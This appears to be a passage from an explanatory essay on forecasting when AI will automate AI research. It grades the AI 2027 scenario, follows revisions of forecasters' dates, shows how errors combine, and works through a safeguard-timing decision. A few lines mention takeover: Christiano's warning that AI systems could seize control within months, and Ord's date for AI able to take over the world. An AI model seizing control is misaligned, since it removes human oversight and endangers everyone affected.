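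The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. A writer at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, argued that this is the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% mainly reflects things less closely tied to what AI can do in practice. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the grade was low mostly because he and Lifland had since decided that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they thought when they wrote the scenario. This moved the whole line down but left its slope about the same. The 17% is therefore a poor measure of pace, but the forecast still started from a wrong figure for the present, and every later date depends on that figure.

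In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for its forecasts. Some of the increase came from new data, but the team had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. SWE-bench was one of the worst results in February, so dropping it would have raised the grade even if nothing had happened since. The biggest miss was now public attention, which showed no increase in the survey the team had chosen to measure it.

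The grades cover only predictions that can be expressed as numbers. Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up well, including AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and concentrates its computing power in mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by February the lead was two months at most.

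*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check of the predictions for mid-2025, was more favorable. It concluded that everything due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, about a month late. Because the forecast was only five months old in August, a one-month delay means a pace of about 83%, which is closer to 65% than the short delay suggests.

The forecasters themselves expected a pace below 1. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it be read as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about a four-in-five chance that reality would be slower. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. If the scenario reaches AGI in the second half of 2027, Kokotajlo's median corresponds to a pace of about 70–85% and Lifland's to 36–44%. The February grade of 65% falls between the two,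 and the August grade fits Kokotajlo's median.

None of this tests the part of the scenario that matters most for AI systems that build their own successors. As one reader of Second Thoughts objected, the scenario combines two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and an enormous jump after that, and the first can come true without the second.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two forecasters' median estimates since 2018 of when AGI will arrive. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a later and broader milestone than a Superhuman AI Researcher. The team extrapolated the 2018 and early 2020 figures from probabilities that Kokotajlo gave for 2040. The last row comes from applying the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo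 and colleagues announced in April 2026.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
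| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his forecast earlier in 2022, after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks. He moved it later in July 2025, because the timelines model had been corrected and AI had slowed developers down in METR's trial. He no longer remembers the reasons for some of his other changes.

Several newspaper articles in early 2026 made the move to later dates look larger than it was, because they compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with the median from the new forecasts. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years.

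By August 2026 the team felt more confident. It had estimated the arrival date of an Automated Coder from time horizons, from company revenue, and from how much AI speeds up coding, and the three estimates were similar. Kokotajlo called this a reason to trust the result somewhat more. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three estimates, and the team admitted that it might have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

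The estimate from coding speed shows how much one judgment can matter. If coding is u times as fast with AI, the method assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present value of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a value of 20 for an Automated Coder:

5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. Anthropic's staff had reported a value of 4, and the team's own reading of the staff surveys gave a doubling time of about three and a half months. Those inputs give nine months, or May 2027. Kokotajlo had deliberately discounted the surveys, since people tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and had also deferred to colleagues who expected slower growth. The caution was reasonable, and it made the forecast a year later.

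### The changes of mind in November 2026

Less than three months after that update, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues derived a research speed-up of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that high by November. The team calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, the scenario had done worst on AI's contribution to research.

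Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Everyone on the team now thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The team produced these dates with a model that had just failed. One method kept only the simulations in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. When the team also required the simulations to match an earlier estimate, a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date was later. This is the standard way to update a model on new evidence, but it relies on the few runs that matched, which were unlikely under the model. If the model was wrong because it leaves something out, those runs leave it out too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the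 error and reached no strong conclusion.

How far off the forecast was also depends on whether the figure of 1.7 is right. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3, and Tadepalli's correction for research computing lowers the speed-up due to AI to 1.4. A forecaster who gave a speed-up of 1.7 a 4% chance could have given 1.4 a much higher one.

Others moved in the same direction that month. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Cotra calling METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, now expected it by 2030. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute, warned that AI systems could plausibly seize control within six to twelve months. *Timelines are getting crazy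 short* (Häggström, 2026) reports that he stressed how uncertain the timing was. His warning is compatible with a median estimate several years away, so it shouldn't be counted as a predicted date.

Much of the movement came from a single report, so these reactions are not independent confirmations. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought many people had not believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace and were now correcting that mistake. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

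Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later decided that people were updating their views too quickly (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR measured progress in automating AI research. People who forecast late dates usually doubt a separate step, that an AI that excels at research would soon match experts in every other field, for example because data from other fields takes time to collect. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about that step. The objection applies much more to the team's dates for AGI and superintelligence than to its date for a system that can build its successor.

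### The 2025 forecasting survey

*AI 2027* is the work of a few people, but Epoch AI analysed forecasts from 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they expected far faster progress than the public did. The table gives their median forecasts.

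| Measure | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
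| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except those for Cybench. Some respondents ignored the existing trend on that benchmark, and others expected companies to avoid publishing scores that might make their models look dangerous.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey had supplied an outdated starting figure. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. By contrast, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, found that revenue, despite growing fast, was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year that the essay had sketched.

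People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted the year's AI progress about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy over one year is therefore weak evidence about whose long-range dates to believe. Two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about how long AI will take to get from those scores to human level.

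### Company targets and expert panels

OpenAI says it met its first target, an automated research intern by September 2026, on time, which would be an error factor of 1. A target is a weaker test than a forecast, because the company can move staff and chips towards it and decide what counts as success. The intern was meant to handle some tasks that take a few days, but in October OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Whether OpenAI met the target therefore depends on how reliable an intern has to be.

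The next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meeting this target just by choosing a convenient definition would be harder, since a system that can carry out research projects should produce visible results. In December 2026 the target was 15 months away. If the wait is three times as long, roughly the same error factor as in Cyc's labour estimate, the system would arrive in September 2030.

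Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes it for being imprecise and for lacking intermediate predictions that could be checked sooner. The piece proposes a version precise enough to test and argues that it will probably turn out to be wrong.

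People outside the companies give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting all kinds of events) on when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that this happens this century.

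These dates are not comparable with those for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which only has to be good at one job. The AI 2027 team's forecast for AGI is a closer match. Its median is around the end of 2027, about a year away, compared with more than twenty years for the panels, a difference of a factor of about twenty. Part of that gap may be because the panels answered before METR's report.

Even so, the team's and the panels' forecasts could both count as order-of-magnitude estimates. A wait ten times as long as the team forecast would end in about 2037, and a wait a tenth as long as the panels forecast would end in 2028. If AI reaches both milestones between 2029 and 2037, all of these forecasts will have been right to within a factor of ten.

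### Whether the errors lean one way

In all the older cases, AI developed more slowly than forecast, and until the summer of 2026 it was also behind the *AI 2027* timetable. But the survey respondents underestimated revenue and progress on most of the benchmarks, and the *AI 2027* team underestimated how much AI would speed up research by November. Kokotajlo in early 2020 and Lifland in mid-2022 also expected AGI decades later than they do now.

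The record also makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were, because predictions that are too early are proved wrong sooner than predictions that are too late. A prediction of 2017 is known to be wrong once 2018 begins without the milestone being reached, but a prediction of 2050 can be shown to be too late only after the milestone is reached. Until then, the only errors anyone can confirm are dates that were too early, and any forecasts that are much too late still count as open.

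The direction of the error seems to depend on what is being forecast. Both *AI 2027* and the survey overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Forecasts of benchmark scores have been fairly accurate, with small errors in both directions. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research have swung the most. Nobody can observe this speedup directly, yet it matters most for predicting when a self-bootstrapping system will arrive.

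### What frequent revisions mean

Even a perfect forecaster's dates will sometimes move, so a shift from 2028 to 2030 and back does not by itself show that the dates are worthless. In the earlier example of a mode, median and mean, the ten equally likely waits were 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 20 and 45 years, with a median of four and a half. If the milestone hasn't arrived when slightly more than two years have passed, the three shortest waits are ruled out. The median of the other seven is seven years from the original date, so the forecast has moved two and a half years later without the forecaster changing their mind.

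A better test is whether anyone could have predicted the direction of the next revision. If a forecaster uses all the available evidence, the next revision should be about as likely to move the date earlier as later. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. Kokotajlo's moved from 2070 to 2027 in a similar run. This suggests that both forecasters were reacting too slowly to a trend. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about November. Two sequences are too few to establish this, since a run of surprising evidence would produce the same pattern.

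The revisions since April 2025 look more like learning in one respect, because the team published its reasons and moved its dates both earlier and later. But the dates are also sensitive to single inputs. Kokotajlo lowered the target horizon in April 2026 because of one impressive model, and in November the whole team changed its dates because of one report. The dates could change again just as fast if METR revises its figure or Anthropic releases the data on research computing that Tadepalli's argument depends on.

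These changes are smaller than they seem when measured as ratios. In January 2026 Kokotajlo expected AGI in about five years and Lifland in nine. If it arrives at the end of 2027, the wait will have been two years, and their estimates will have been too long by factors of 2.5 and 4.5. Even Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 would be off by a factor of only about 5.5, and Lifland's 2021 median of 2060 by about 6. Someone who had planned around any of those dates would still have been badly unprepared.

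## Setting the range of an estimate and deciding how much to rest on it

A forecast that is wrong by a factor of three ruins some plans but doesn't affect others. Anyone relying on a forecast therefore needs a range as well as a median, and needs to know which part of that range their decision depends on.

### How errors combine

Most estimates of this kind multiply or divide several uncertain numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 3,000 person-years of research remain, that 500 researchers will do the work, and that AI will make them three times as fast. The estimated wait is

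3,000 ÷ (500 × 3) = 2 years

Suppose also that the true value of each input has an 80% chance of lying between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. If all three inputs turned out three times worse than estimated, the wait would be 27 times as long, or 54 years. Each input has a 10% chance of being at least that much worse, so if the errors are independent, the chance that all three are is one in a thousand.

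The lognormal distribution gives a more realistic range. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell curve, which makes it as likely to be more than three times its median as less than a third of it. This shape suits waiting times, which can't fall below zero but can be very long. Multiplying lognormal quantities adds their logarithms, and independent errors in a sum partly cancel out. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the error factors at the ends of the inputs' 80% ranges, the error factor F for the result is

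ln F = √((ln F₁)² + (ln F₂)² + (ln F₃)²)

Three factors of 3 give an F of about 6.7, so the 80% range for the two-year estimate runs from under four months to about 13 years.

If the errors always occur together, none of them cancel out and the combined factor is 27. Usually the errors are partly correlated. For example, a forecaster who is too impressed by current models will probably underestimate the remaining work and overestimate the speed-up. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the combined factor is about 15, which is too wide for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

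Because the formula squares each term, the most uncertain input contributes most of the combined uncertainty. For example, three inputs uncertain by factors of 10, 2 and 2 give an estimate uncertain by a factor of about 12. Learning both of the better-known inputs exactly would only reduce this to 10, while narrowing the most uncertain one from 10 to 5 would reduce it to less than 7.

The lengths of successive stages have to be added instead. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) points out that the median of a sum of lognormal quantities is larger than the sum of their medians. Two stages with medians of 12 months, each uncertain threefold either way, have a median total of about 28 months rather than 24, because a slow stage can add far more time than a fast one can save. Adding up median stage lengths therefore gives a date that is somewhat too early.

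The lognormal distribution also assumes that the system eventually arrives. If the median is 24 months with a threefold range, adding a separate 20% chance that the planned approach never works moves the median to about 32 months and raises the chance of waiting more than ten years from 3% to 22%. At the early end, a tenfold range around 24 months gives a 10% chance of arrival within about ten weeks, less time than it can take to train a leading model. A forecaster who thinks a new training run is necessary should lower that chance by hand.

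### Widening a range from past errors

People's ranges are usually too narrow, and a forecaster's own record shows roughly how much to widen them. Suppose someone has always given 80% ranges of twofold either way, and only five of ten results fell inside. In a bell curve, half of all cases lie within 0.67 standard deviations of the middle and 80% lie within 1.28. The range should therefore have been 1.28 ÷ 0.67, or 1.9, times as wide on a logarithmic scale:

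2^1.9 ≈ 3.7

The next range should run from the median divided by 3.7 to the median multiplied by 3.7. For the software developers whose "90%" ranges contained the result 60–70% of the time, the same calculation would widen a threefold range to a sevenfold one. If most misses were on the same side, the forecaster should also move the median.

Ten resolved forecasts are enough to suspect overconfidence but not to measure it precisely. If a forecaster's 80% ranges were well calibrated, five or fewer out of ten would contain the true value about 3% of the time. Few forecasts about automating AI research have resolved, so forecasters have to learn from errors on related questions, which are hard to convert into a correction, in years, to an estimated arrival date.

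One such error comes from the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the wait was far less than a tenth of what the median expert expected. But according to a reader's comment, the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and earlier models had together already solved three. Two more solved problems are too little evidence to justify widening every AI forecast to match this error.

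An error in an input can also produce a proportionally smaller error in the date. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, time horizons on easily checked software tasks were expected to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks but turned out to be about 20 times as long, an error factor of 5. A fivefold increase in the horizon is 2.3 doublings, which take about eight months at the current pace. In a two-year forecast, an eight-month error is a factor of 1.5 at most.

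### Why agreement between models can mislead

Several models that give similar dates justify a narrower range only if their errors are independent. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes three well-known models that share an input. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train human-level AI by comparing it with what it would take to train a human brain, and got a median date of 2050. Two later models, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's, added the effect of AI on research but estimated the computing power needed in the same way. If the comparison with the brain is badly wrong, all three dates are wrong in the same direction.

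Extra models help little when they all share an uncertain input. Suppose each of four models has a threefold error in a shared input and an independent threefold error of its own. One model alone has a combined error factor of 4.7. Averaging the four on a logarithmic scale halves the models' own errors but leaves the shared one unchanged, which gives a factor of 3.4. Adding more models can never bring it below 3. Treating all four as independent would give 2.2, and the resulting range would be much too narrow.

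*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. It rates the specific dates that forecasters publish as weak evidence. It treats the general shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence, because the shift appears in surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models. However, it warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. That warning applies to the shift too, since the people who answer surveys and trade on prediction markets read the same forecasting models. The shift is probably real, but it is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests.

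### A worked decision

Suppose a government is deciding whether to set up a team that can inspect new AI systems before companies use them to build others. Preparing this safeguard takes 18 months, and the median forecast for the first self-bootstrapping system is 24 months. For a lognormal wait, the chance that the system arrives before time t is

Φ(1.28 × ln(t / median) / ln F)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The table compares two 80% ranges around the same median.

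| | Threefold either way | Tenfold either way |
|---|---|---|
| 80% range | 8 months to 6 years | 10 weeks to 20 years |
| Arrives within 18 months | 37% | 44% |
| Arrives within 30 months | 60% | 55% |
| Takes more than 5 years | 14% | 31% |
| Takes more than 10 years | 3% | 18.5% |

If the government starts now, the chance that the system arrives before the safeguard is ready is 37% with the narrower range and 44% with the wider one. If it waits a year, the safeguard will be ready in 30 months, and those chances rise to 60% and 55%. The delay therefore adds 23 percentage points of risk with the narrower range and 11 with the wider one, because the wider range includes more cases in which the system comes too early for either plan or late enough for both.

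Suppose the safeguard would prevent all of some harm if it were ready in time. If starting a year early costs less than 11% of that harm, the government should start now under either range, and if it costs more than 23%, waiting is better under either range. The government needs to know how wide the range should be only if the cost falls between those figures. Waiting would also bring new evidence, but the system has a 21% or 35% chance, depending on the range, of arriving during that year, before anyone could use the evidence.

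A better median would help this decision more than a better range. Doubling the median from 24 to 48 months, with a threefold range, lowers the chance of arrival within 18 months from 37% to 13%. Keeping the median at 24 months and widening the range from threefold to tenfold raises that chance from 37% to only 44%.

Long projects depend much more on the range. In the table, a training programme that is useful only if the wait exceeds ten years has a 3% chance of being needed under the narrower range and an 18.5% chance under the wider one. Neither range is precise enough for a plan that needs the date to within four months, since even the narrower one gives only a 16% chance of arrival that close to the median.

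The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that people give up on long projects too easily. He estimates in an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), that the risk of AI getting there first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. That loss is acceptable if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. Ord's median forecast for AI powerful enough to take over the world is 2038. If the median were 24 months away, a five-year project would lose 86% or 69% of its value, so it would have to be about seven or three times as valuable, respectively, as one that pays off immediately. Some projects are that valuable, but far fewer than would be worthwhile on Ord's forecast.

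Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* separates the probability of each scenario from its leverage, which is how much good a given strategy would do if that scenario happened. Both matter when deciding which scenario to prepare for. If preparing for arrival within 18 months would do twice as much good as preparing for a later arrival, the early scenario deserves more weight even at a probability of 37%. Forethought points out that later arrival leaves more time to gather resources and work out what to do with them. This counts against the common assumption that early arrival has higher leverage because fewer people are preparing for it and the risk of losing control is greater.

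### The dispute over acting on weak models

titotal criticized *AI 2027*'s timelines model, but objected most strongly to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". In physics, titotal's field, a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. Instead of a better forecast, titotal recommended making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that could end badly if the forecast is wrong.

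In the comments on the critique, Ben West asked which better-supported model people should use instead. Someone who ignores the forecast still has to decide whether to change jobs or prepare a safeguard, and even by carrying on as before, they are relying on some assumption about how soon AI will arrive. West argued that intuition is also a kind of model, and that people have no special reason to trust it over the published one. Eli Lifland added that choosing a plan that holds up under uncertainty requires at least a vague idea of how likely the various outcomes are.

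Another commenter, JWS, replied that a bad formal model can be worse than none, because people find its numbers more convincing than they should. JWS cited an influential economics paper on government debt that people used to justify austerity in Europe in the 2010s before others found a spreadsheet error in it. Gregory Lewis suggested using a wide collection of models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving very little weight to the one in *AI 2027*. However, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

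Later events haven't settled the argument. The blogger titotal drew six curves through METR's results to show how little the data could rule out. On these curves, superhuman coders arrive anywhere from within a year to never. Two of the curves have AI reaching at least one of the *AI 2027* forecasters' targets by mid-2026, but the best public models are still well short of both targets. The other four curves remain possible.

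In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lifland agreed that people mostly shouldn't do things that would backfire if AI took a long time. The inspection team in the example passes titotal's test, because it would still be useful if the system arrived in 2040. Spending one's retirement savings fails it, because that decision depends on the chance of a very long wait, and that chance is the least reliable part of any of these forecasts. A weak model can therefore justify an inexpensive or reversible step, but not an irreversible one that would be disastrous if the date were wrong.

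Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. Sarma and colleagues note that under-preparing for AI could be catastrophic, while early spending on technical expertise and testing would be useful anyway. But they warn that the threat of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution, and that the harm from bad regulation is hard to see because nobody can count the inventions it prevented. They recommend starting with measures that are useful whenever AI arrives, and stating the assumed timing for all the others. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt a measure that is expensive and helps only if AI arrives soon.

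### Asking in advance what would change a forecast

Forecasters can make their estimates more useful by saying beforehand how particular evidence would change them. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

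The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants were asked to imagine that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median hardly moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, closing most of the gap. Imagining a score above human level on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, made little difference to either group, because many participants already expected that by 2027. Even if an evaluation measures ability well, passing it can't settle a disagreement when both sides already expect AI to pass.

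Answers like these can be checked for consistency. If a superforecaster gives the month-long result a 25% chance and would then move from 8% to 18%, its absence has to lower the forecast to about 5%, because

0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 5% ≈ 8%

A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a success but not lower it after a failure has made a mistake somewhere.

The two groups disagreed far more about consequences. For each of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close that gap, so much of the policy disagreement would remain even with better evidence about AI research.

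METR calls these results only suggestive. The sample was small, some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the threefold acceleration differently. The experts' half-point change in particular could easily be due to chance. The main question will resolve soon, since any two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by January 2027. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is still short of threefold.

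In a later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how their estimates of biological risk would depend on the results of a real trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Their estimates moved much closer together after they saw the results. But by then they had also seen one another's forecasts, which can make estimates converge without making them more accurate.

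Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose similar signs in advance that would prompt them to review their plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. To use this sign, governments would first have to define "substantially". By Anthropic's ratings for August 2026, AI was well below the threshold if it has to lead the work (26%), but far above it if it only has to do large chunks of the work (more than 90%). Sarma and colleagues also caution against automatic responses, because AI has already passed many tests that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy.

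### A checklist for a published estimate

- Which event does the date refer to, and how will anyone know that it has happened? In a survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.
- Is the date a mode, a median or a mean, and what are the 10th and 90th percentiles?
- Which input affects the date most, and did someone measure it or guess it?
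- Does the estimate count AI's help twice, or leave out the time people need for review?
- What chance does the forecaster give to current methods not being enough?
- How many of the forecaster's earlier ranges contained the result?
- Do the models that agree with the estimate share an input with it?
- What result in the next year would move the date, in which direction, and by how much?
- Would the decision change if the wait were three times as long, or a third as long? If not, a more precise date isn't needed.
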